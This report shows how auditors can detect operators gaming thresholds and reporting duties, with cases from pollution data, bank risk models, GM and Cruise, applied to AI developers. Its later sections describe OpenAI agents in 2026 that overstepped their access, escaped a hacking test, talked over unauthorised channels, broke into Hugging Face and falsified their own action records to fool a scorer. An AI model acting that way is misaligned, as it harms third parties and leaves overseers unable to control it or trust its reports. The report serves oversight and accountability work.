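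Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested ten years of these reports from 113 cities. They obtained the confidential pollutant concentrations behind the index because the index formula changes slope at certain levels. For sulphur dioxide the slope changes at 100, so even unmanipulated readings would be three times as dense just above 100 as just below it. An auditor who tested the published index for that pollutant could easily miss manipulation.

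For coarse particles, the pollutant behind most of the bad days, 61 cities (55% of those tested) had significantly more readings just below the cut-off than just above. At the 5% significance level, five or six cities would be expected to show this by chance. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, an earlier study of 37 large cities, found a similar pattern in the index itself.

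Ghanem and Zhang also ran the test at two cut-offs that had no official meaning and found no comparable jumps, so the jump appears where cities had an incentive to report lower figures. Any auditor can copy this check. The test flagged only 26 cities for sulphur dioxide, which seldom kept a day from counting as a blue-sky day.

Cities could also get more blue-sky days honestly, and some temporarily closed factories or required cleaner fuel. The paper argues that these measures would create a hump in the reported figures rather than a cliff, because no city can control its air precisely enough to stop just short of the cut-off. That seems right for cities, but it would not hold for a plant with an automatic valve.

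A city could also have produced the cliff without making up any readings. A valid daily average for particles needed only 12 hours of monitoring, so staff could have discarded readings from the most polluted hours and blamed faulty equipment.

The authors then compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather. In nine pairs, the reported pollution differed in ways that the weather didn't explain, mostly on clear days with little wind. The authors suggest that officials understated pollution when the air looked clean enough for people to believe them. Local geography could explain some of the differences, and the comparison doesn't show which city in a pair may have misreported its pollution.

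The cliff test also doesn't measure how much a city manipulated its figures. A larger test statistic means greater confidence that a jump exists, but the jump may be small. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated the amount directly. For Beijing, the estimate was between 4% and 16.8% of reported blue-sky days a year.

The test would not detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because the whole distribution would shift and leave no cliff. Detecting that bias requires an independent series of measurements. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) covers a later period, when outside firms ran the monitoring stations. According to slides on the study, of the same title (2026), reported fine-particle pollution fell 6% after local governments started buying services from the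 firms that monitored them, while satellite measurements showed no change.

### Setting forecasts against outcomes

Banks' risk models need a different test because banks report a forecast. A large bank can use its own model to estimate how much its trading portfolio might lose in a day. The usual figure, value-at-risk, is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A lower figure lets the bank hold less capital, its own money that absorbs losses, so the bank gains by reporting a low one. Supervisors can't easily inspect the model, but they can count exceptions, the days on which losses exceeded the forecast.

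The test takes 250 daily forecasts and the 250 results that followed, about a year's trading. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, puts a bank with up to four exceptions in a green zone, one with five to nine in a yellow zone (now officially "amber"), and one with ten or more in a red zone. If exceptions are independent of one another, the chance that a correct model leaves green is

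P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k), summing over k = 0 to 4,

which is about 11%. The same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.01, and 0.98 in place of 0.99, describes a model whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should. Such a model has about a 44% chance of staying in green.

| True rate of exceptions | Chance of green (0–4) | Chance of yellow (5–9) | Chance of red (10 or more) |
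|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 4% | 3% | 43% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. The Basel Committee says it uses three zones instead of a single pass mark for this reason. A bank in the yellow zone may be honest and unlucky, so before acting, the supervisor should encourage it to explain itself. In the red zone, bad luck is no longer a believable explanation.

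More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a supervisor who challenged any bank with 16 or more exceptions would wrongly challenge about 5% of correct models and miss about 15% of those with a 2% exception rate. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and few banks keep the same model and a similar portfolio for that long.

A market crisis can produce a run of exceptions at a bank that used its model in good faith, and the table is based on the assumption that exceptions don't cluster. The count also depends on how a day's result is defined. Trades made during the day can cause losses that the forecast wasn't meant to cover, and fee income can hide losses that the forecast should have covered. Banks therefore have to count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once as if the previous evening's positions had stayed unchanged, and report the higher number.

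### Banks that understated their risk

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines whether exceptions became more common when a bank had more to gain from a low forecast. It uses 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

The banks' forecasts were far too cautious before 2007 and far too optimistic during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. A correct model would produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the banks had 0.09 a quarter before 2007 and 1.52 during the crisis. An auditor who pooled all the years would have noticed neither error, because the overall average was 0.54, close to the expected rate.

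The main result is that when a bank's equity (the part of its funding that belongs to its owners) fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, bringing the total to about three times the usual number. Taking more risk wouldn't explain this, because a riskier portfolio should raise the forecast along with the losses. The authors estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%.

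The main innocent explanation is that some banks had bad models, which failed in the crisis just as their equity was falling. The study compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes the effects of lasting differences in skill and of shocks that hit every bank. It also compared banks on either side of the yellow boundary. Banks that already had four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters would probably end the year in yellow anyway, so they had less to lose from another. They averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

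This second comparison is less convincing than it looks, because only 24 of the observations were in the yellow group and a bank with a bad model would also keep having exceptions. The authors reply that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly at the boundary, and the gap remained when they looked only at banks close to the boundary. The equity result is better evidence, since a merely incompetent bank has no obvious reason to get worse whenever its capital runs short.

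The penalty was also weak. Under the rules at the time, a bank in the red zone had to hold up to a third more capital for its trading risk. A bank that understated its risk by 20% and then received the full penalty would have held only about 7% more capital than an honest one (0.8 × 1.33 ≈ 1.07), after a period of holding 20% less. Banks in the yellow and red zones also faced closer scrutiny, which this calculation leaves out.

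### Different banks' ratings of the same loan

Waiting for outcomes is slow when the event is rare, such as a company defaulting on a large loan. If several operators assess the same thing, an auditor can compare their estimates immediately. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares banks' estimates for large US loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank reported its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default, and a higher estimate generally meant the bank had to hold more capital.

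The study compared each bank's estimate of a loan's default probability with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. Some banks were consistently below the median, and they tended to be those with the least capital. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, which is large when the median loan had an estimated default probability of 0.7%. For a typical loan, that gap could change the basis for the capital requirement by a third.

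A bank with little capital might honestly be more optimistic about risk, and hold less capital for that reason. Plosser and Santos tested this explanation first by following the same banks over time. Each bank's risk estimates moved with its own capital, which a fixed attitude to risk wouldn't explain. They then compared the estimates with the interest rates on the loans, which should be higher for riskier borrowers. Estimates from banks with little capital explained those rates less well than estimates from other banks. An optimistic bank should still set rates according to its own beliefs, so this suggests that the banks with little capital reported different figures from the ones they used to set prices.

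This test cannot detect bias that all the banks share. If every bank on a loan halves its estimate, the median also halves.

### Missing readings

An operator can keep every reported figure accurate and still avoid a threshold by skipping measurements when readings are likely to be high. To look for this, an auditor needs the measurement schedule, a record of which measurements staff missed, and some advance sign of when high readings were likely.

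*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) applied this idea to US air monitors. State and local governments run the monitors and face the consequences if the readings show that a county has broken federal limits. A monitor is usually allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled data each quarter, or about 22 days. Many of the agencies also forecast pollution and issue public alerts before bad days, so they could time the gaps to fall on those days.

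The study began with a pollution monitor on a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed lanes to a nearby bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams, and the monitor recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. EPA attributed the gap to equipment failure. It began three days before the lanes closed, which is at least as consistent with a fault as with a deliberate shutdown. The study also found that the monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings, but that the share was 28 percentage points lower on the days of 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. That amounts to only about six extra missing days, so on its own the pattern justifies little more than asking questions.

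The authors then tested 1,359 monitors. For each one, they compared the drop on alert days with the drops they got by assigning the alerts to random dates. They flagged a monitor if its real drop was larger than nearly all the random ones. Testing so many monitors at the 5% level would flag about 68 by chance, so they also corrected for the number of tests. The monitors that remained formed clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Random faults wouldn't produce such clusters, though a shared maintenance contractor might.

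EPA officials gave the authors an innocent explanation: agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a high-pollution day. An auditor could check this against the maintenance log and ask why staff didn't do the work a few days earlier. The reason matters for deciding whether anyone did wrong, but the record is unrepresentative either way. The authors estimated that fine-particle pollution at the flagged monitors exceeded the daily standard on 2.7% of the missing days.

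An operator can also change its behaviour to suit the monitoring schedule. Some US air pollution monitors run only one day in six, on dates published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air in those areas was significantly worse on unmonitored days. No reading was false or missing, so only an outside measurement could have revealed the difference.

### Changes of method near the limit

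The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how one of the bank's trading units broke its own value-at-risk limit in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The unit's analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated risk. In late January, while still over its limit, the unit hurriedly adopted a new model that halved the reported figure. That ended the breach, and the traders went on to take much larger risks. In May the bank withdrew the model after finding that it contained formula errors and relied on data typed in by hand.

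The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received routine notices of both the breach and the new model, but did not ask why the bank had changed the model or how the reported risk could halve overnight. In February and March the bank also began leaving key data about the unit out of its standard reports, and the regulator didn't notice.

The timing alone doesn't prove avoidance, because the analysts could have been right that the old model was too strict, and a breach often prompts people to examine a model closely. To help tell whether the change was a correction or a way around the limit, the auditor can ask for the old and new methods to be run side by side on the same positions for several months. The limit should continue to apply to the old figure until somebody outside the unit has approved the new one. The auditor can also list every change of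 method over several years, with its date, how close the operator was to the limit, and whether the change raised or lowered the figure. If staff were only trying to be more accurate, some of the changes should have raised it.

Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, made such a list for 17 large banks, classifying changes where possible by whether they implied more or less capital. Banks whose losses had often exceeded their forecasts were less likely to report moving to stricter models, although one might expect the opposite.

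The choice of method can change a reported figure substantially without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that permitted choices, such as how many years of past prices to use, could lower a bank's reported risk by 10% to 50%. Banks with little equity were 30% less likely to make the cautious choices. Outside volatile periods, the lower figures did not lead to frequent exceptions, so the Basel test would not have caught them in most years. Checking for suspicious changes in method would also miss a bank that chose a lenient method at the start.

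### What transfers to AI developers

The pile-up test is the least suited to AI developers, because it needs dozens of readings close to a numerical limit and a developer makes only a few determinations a year. Even if a developer had ten scores close to its thresholds and eight were just below, that wouldn't be enough to accuse it of avoidance, since an honest developer would get eight or more below about 5.5% of the time. Pooling the scores of several developers would give a larger sample, but a sharp drop just above the thresholds in the pooled data wouldn't identify the developer responsible.

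Numerical limits such as xAI's are also rare, and when a threshold is described in words, a determination that a model falls short of it gives an auditor no number to plot. The auditor can still compare the wording of successive determinations. Over several models in 2026, Anthropic became less confident in its judgements about its threshold for novel biological weapons but continued to place the models below it. Avoidance would produce this pattern, but so would steadily improving models that haven't yet reached the threshold.

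Developers also change tests with each model, often for good reasons, as when OpenAI replaced a public cyber test for Astra. But if a developer replaces a test whenever scores approach the threshold, no one will ever have a series of comparable scores to examine.

Comparing several assessments of the same model is much more promising, because it needs few cases. If a developer's score were equally likely to be above or below an outside tester's, the developer would have the lower score on all of six models only once in 64 times. EPA found more leaks than the company had reported at every one of the 17 refineries it checked, which on the same assumption would happen about once in 131,000 times. The outside tester may have tried harder or had a later version of the model, so the auditor needs to know how each side ran its test. But outsiders usually have less time and computing power, so their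 scores should tend to be lower, and consistently higher scores would need explaining.

Developers also make forecasts, but seldom in a form that anyone can score. A claim that a model is "unlikely" to help with a weapon can't be proved right or wrong often enough to score. A developer could instead give a 95% probability that no outside team will get a model past a stated score within six months. If the developer is well calibrated, about one in 20 such forecasts should fail, and the chance of four or more failing is only about 1.6%. If each forecast had only an 80% chance of being right, that chance would be about 59%. Making 20 forecasts is realistic across several models and kinds of risk, but forecasts about the same model will tend to fail together, which makes the evidence weaker than these figures imply.

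An auditor can check for missing tests without statistics, by comparing a developer's successive safety reports and listing the tests that disappear. But an outsider sees only the tests the developer chose to report, and can't tell whether staff dropped a missing test, never planned it, or ran it and left it out because they disliked the result.

### What developers would have to publish

Most of the information these checks need already exists inside the companies.

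| Check | What the developer would publish | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-up below a threshold | Every run of a threshold test, with its date, model version, number of tasks and score | Few runs per developer, so it works mainly across the industry |
| Forecasts against outcomes | Dated probabilities for events that somebody else can verify, with a deadline | The developer may choose easy forecasts |
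| Several assessments of one model | The developer's and outside testers' scores, with the time, tools and computing power each used | Both may share the same blind spot |
| Missing tests | A list of planned tests, filed before testing starts, with a reason for each one not run | The developer may plan too little |
| Changes of method | Scores on the old and new tests for at least one model | The old test may be too easy to be informative |

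Developers would probably resist the requirement to publish every run more than any other, since early runs are often full of bugs. But a developer that can choose which run to report can usually find a low one. If a model's true pass rate is 50% on a test of 100 tasks, and the threshold is also 50%, a single run falls below the threshold about 46% of the time. With three runs, at least one falls below it about 84% of the time. A developer could still mark a run as faulty and give the reason, as long as it listed the run.

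Publishing some of this information would help attackers, particularly details of how testers elicited a model's best performance. Scores, dates and version numbers reveal much less than the tasks themselves, and a developer could give the sensitive parts to a regulator in confidence. Publishing more would also change developers' behaviour. A developer that knew about the pile-up test could choose tests on which its models were far from the threshold, and no analysis of the scores would reveal that.

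A regulator that could obtain only one item should probably ask for the list of planned tests. The list is useful even when there is only one model to audit, and it takes almost no work to produce. A specialist could also read it before any results exist and object if the tests are too easy.

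## Checking that required reports were made on time

An operator that reaches a threshold often has to report it as well as act on it. The duty to report works like a second commitment, with its own trigger and deadline, and the operator usually decides whether that trigger has been met too. An operator can carry out the required response and still fail to report properly, either by never sending a report or by sending one on time that leaves out important information.

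For each reporting duty, the auditor establishes which events must be reported, whose knowledge of an event starts the reporting period, how long that period lasts and who receives the report. Most disputes are about when the period starts, because months can pass between a technician noticing a problem and a committee deciding what it is.

### What starts the clock

Under long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, US reactor operators must telephone the agency within one, four or eight hours of an urgent event. For example, they must report within four hours of starting a shutdown that the technical specifications require. Many events also require a written report within 60 days of discovery. Under NRC guidance, the 60 days start when a technician sees the problem, even if no engineer reviews it until later.

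Car makers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. In 1983 a federal court held, in a case against General Motors, that the duty also arises when a manufacturer should have determined that a defect exists. Otherwise a company could postpone its report indefinitely by never deciding whether there was a defect.

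California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law doesn't define discovery or specify whose knowledge counts, so a developer could argue that the 15 days start only when its lawyers finish their analysis. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closes much of that gap. It gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

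| Rules | Reportable event | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Emergencies, forced shutdowns, serious faults | The event itself for calls; discovery by any member of staff for written reports | 1, 4 or 8 hours by phone; 60 days in writing | NRC |
| US vehicles | A defect that affects safety | The maker determines that it exists, or should have | 5 working days | NHTSA |
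| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer "discovers" it | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, any appropriate authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, any appropriate authority |
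| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The two state laws cover the same four kinds of incident. Three require harm to have already happened: a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risks involve single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

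The EU's Code of Practice has a wider range of triggers. It sets its shortest deadline, two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report whether or not they sign.

None of these incident duties starts when a model reaches a capability threshold. In California, a developer would have no incident to report if it found that an unreleased model had crossed one of the developer's own thresholds. The state might learn of the crossing from a summary of the risks of internal use, which large developers send every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. In New York, the regulator has to agree to any other schedule.

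The EU does have one notice that depends directly on a threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 computing operations, or of learning that it will. The developer calculates the total itself, but an auditor can check it against records of which chips ran and for how long, which is much easier than checking a judgement about weapons.

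### What becomes public and what authorities can demand

Much of what developers report stays confidential, so an outside auditor who finds no public report can't conclude that the developer didn't report.

| Law | What the developer publishes | What only the authority receives | Power to demand evidence or an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Its safety framework; changes to it, with reasons, within 30 days; summaries of risk assessments with each release | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The Act gives the Office of Emergency Services none; the Attorney General can sue and use general powers of investigation |
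| New York | The same | The same | No express audit power; the new office can make rules and consider additional reporting, including after an incident |
| EU | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts, with powers in force since August 2026 |

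From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies, so the public will see a little of the confidential material. New York's equivalent starts a year later. Both states let developers redact what they publish but require them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an auditor should ask for it early.

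*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That criticism seems fair for reporting, since the office that receives the reports has no power under the Act to look for missing ones. In autumn 2026, California passed laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

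New York has more scope to tighten its rules without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the financial regulator's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The Act doesn't specify whose knowledge inside a company starts the 72-hour reporting period, so the regulator could use this authority to specify it.

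In Europe, the weak point is public access to the reports. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the EU Code and SB 53, the developer gives full model reports to the AI Office but publishes summaries only "as necessary". A European regulator can therefore check far more than a Californian one, but an independent researcher may be able to check less under the European rules than under California's.

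### General Motors' ignition switch

The General Motors (GM) ignition switch case shows how long a failure can stay hidden when the clock for a reporting deadline starts late. In 2002 GM approved a switch that turned more easily than its own specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

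GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2005 but classified it as a matter of customer convenience, because a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car. They overlooked the effect on the airbags. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, concluded in 2014 that this classification affected much of what followed. Cost would not have mattered if the engineers had called the fault a safety defect, but it was a legitimate objection to fixing an inconvenience, and GM rejected the proposed fixes partly because of it.

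In 2006 the GM engineer responsible for the ignition switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later compared model years couldn't see why newer cars failed less often. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper's crash report linked the key's position to the airbags' failure to deploy. GM and NHTSA both had copies on file, but neither followed up.

On Friday 31 January 2014, GM's recall committee decided on a recall, and the company notified NHTSA on 7 February, exactly five working days later. The report was on time if the delay is counted from GM's own decision, but the delay is very different if counted from other starting points.

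| What people at GM knew, or had on file | When | Time until GM told NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| The switch could cut the engine on the road | By 2005 | About nine years |
| A police report linked the key's position to the airbags | 2007 | Nearly seven years |
| Some staff understood that the switch could disable the airbags | Spring 2012 | Nearly two years |
| An expert for a dead driver's family had shown that the switch's design changed | April 2013 | About nine months |
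| The recall committee had decided | 31 January 2014 | Five working days |

In May 2014 GM admitted to NHTSA that it had reported the ignition switch defect late, and it paid $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty. In 2015 it agreed with federal prosecutors to forfeit $900 million and accepted that, from spring 2012, it had failed to disclose the defect. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, but its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

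The original label may have been an honest mistake. Valukas described engineers who didn't understand how their own cars worked, and prosecutors dated the concealment only from 2012. When a reporting deadline runs from the operator's own classification, a report can therefore be late through ignorance as well as bad faith, and the records look the same in both cases.

To check whether staff wrongly classified reportable problems as minor, an auditor can take a random sample of problems closed as minor and have a specialist classify them again without seeing the original label. For every report the operator did send, the auditor should find the earliest record of each fact in it. The operator should explain any long gap between the first record and the official date of discovery. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as when staff could understand a fault only after a second crash.

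### Cruise's crash report

An operator can also report on time and leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA's rules at the time required a report within a day and an update after ten days. Cruise filed both but did not mention the dragging in either.

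More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. In some meetings, staff played a video of the crash, or tried to play it over a poor internet connection, but did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and another $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors over its false report.

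An auditor who checked only the filing dates would have passed Cruise. A better test is to collect what the company had when it filed, such as video, vehicle data and staff messages, and look for any fact that would have changed the regulator's response. In Cruise's case, watching the video once would have revealed such a fact.

A developer could easily make the same omission under the state AI laws. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but doesn't have to. The stricter EU Code calls for updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

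### Finding events the operator did not report

Tracing reports backwards can't uncover events that the operator never reported. To find those, an auditor needs a list that somebody else compiled, such as customer complaints, insurance claims, hospital admissions, police reports or the records of a company that the operator harmed.

The auditor obtains the outside list without telling the operator which cases are on it, and removes any cases that didn't meet the legal definition of a reportable event. The auditor then matches the remaining cases to the operator's reports by date, place and type of harm, and asks the operator to explain each case with no match. Matching is usually the hardest step, because an insurer may record the date of the claim while the operator records the date of the accident.

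Two lists also allow an estimate of how many events are on neither. Suppose an operator reported 40 events, an insurer's list contains 30 that qualify, and 20 are on both. The operator reported two-thirds of the insurer's cases. If it reported the same share of all events, the total is

N = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60.

The two lists together contain 50 different events, so about 10 are missing from both. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 30 outside cases. The operator's true reporting rate could be from about 49% to 81%, which would put the total number of events between about 50 and 80.

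The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. But a serious accident tends to produce both a report and a claim, while a minor one may produce neither. The lists then overlap more than the formula assumes, so the estimate is too low. An auditor can reduce this problem by making separate estimates for serious and minor events.

In a 2006 study in Michigan, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues matched the official survey of employers against other records, such as workers' compensation claims. They estimated that the survey missed about two-thirds of work-related injuries and illnesses. The undercount doesn't necessarily mean that employers concealed cases, since workers don't tell them about every injury.

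The list an auditor checks reports against can also be found inside the company, as it could at Honda. Car makers must regularly report to NHTSA how many claims of death and injury they have received. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, partly because it had left out 1,729 such claims over 11 years. It blamed data entry errors, faulty computer coding and too narrow a reading of the rule. An auditor who compared the legal department's claims register with the reports to NHTSA would have noticed the gap in the first year or two, whatever its cause.

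AI developers have no equivalent of an insurer with thousands of claims. But an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's systems leaves traces in that organisation's logs, which the developer can't edit. If the developer warns a software supplier about a flaw, the supplier also has a dated record that someone at the developer knew of the flaw by then.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that had left an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have published dates for the incident, which makes it a useful case for deciding when the time limit for a report should start.

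On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, and on 20 July they connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly the next day, and a week later added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI reported its agents' involvement sooner than any of the AI laws would have required.

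OpenAI had earlier signals, though, which it later described in a technical report. The table applies the lengths of the New York and California deadlines to each signal. The comparison is only an illustration, because the New York law was not yet in force and it is doubtful whether either law's definition covers the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
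|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal system | 8 July | 20 July |
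| 20 July | Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | 23 July | 4 August |

The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. A 72-hour deadline running from 5 July would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the compromise began. A 15-day deadline would have allowed the report to arrive as late as 20 July, a week after it ended. Only the shorter deadline would have given the authority a chance to prevent the compromise, and the authority would have had to understand the report and act on it within three days.

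OpenAI's staff responded on 5 July. They took the system offline and warned its supplier of a flaw the next day, then resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An auditor should be careful about judging those signals in hindsight, since alerts in a busy research network are often false alarms. The 5 July finding is harder to excuse than the others because staff had already confirmed a serious compromise.

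### Whether the law required a report

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in, and that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The first claim is probably right under most of the definition of a reportable incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The second claim overstates the exclusion, which applies only to models that deceive their developer, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its developer.

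It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the legal sense. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. A regulator could call that subverting OpenAI's monitoring, but would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably dispute both points, so this looks more like a gap in the law than a clear breach.

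A federal bill introduced that month, the AI Kill Switch Act, would leave a wider gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only a short list of events, and only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". One reason to exempt testing is that testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to file a report every time they succeeded might test less. Lawmakers could exempt what happens inside the test environment and still require a report of anything that reaches outside it, such as damage to another company.

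OpenAI has since asked California for stricter rules. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against the law the year before and that the extra cost would burden smaller competitors most. If this wording were used to trigger reporting, it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but might not cover the compromise that staff found on 5 July, because that system belonged to OpenAI.

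### METR's investigation and the states' letter

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at the company and read the agents' own records, which included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that around 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

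This was far more access than outsiders usually get, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps they had pointed out. But Wijk and colleagues could establish only what the agents did, not when OpenAI's staff knew about it, which matters most for reporting. OpenAI had limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning and everything after the attack, and had also left its own investigation out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The researchers acknowledge that not wanting to discourage future cooperation affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

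METR has since argued for wider investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. A narrower one would come first to establish basic facts, and that would be a good time to determine who knew what on which date, before memories fade and logs are deleted.

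On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve 11 categories of records, including everything about its "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion and any earlier intrusions by its models (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to stop such hacking tests until it could show that it ran them safely. The letter didn't require OpenAI to hand over any records, but it warned of court sanctions if relevant ones disappeared. An auditor who suspects a late report should send a similar request immediately, because chat messages and alert logs are often the first records a company deletes and the best evidence of when staff knew.

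### More than 80 losses of control

More incidents came to light over the following months, and OpenAI did not always disclose them itself. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate. Agents had also taken over a German website in the spring, and company officials had known about the takeover for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI did disclose that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

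In November, California sued OpenAI over the incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had made public and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

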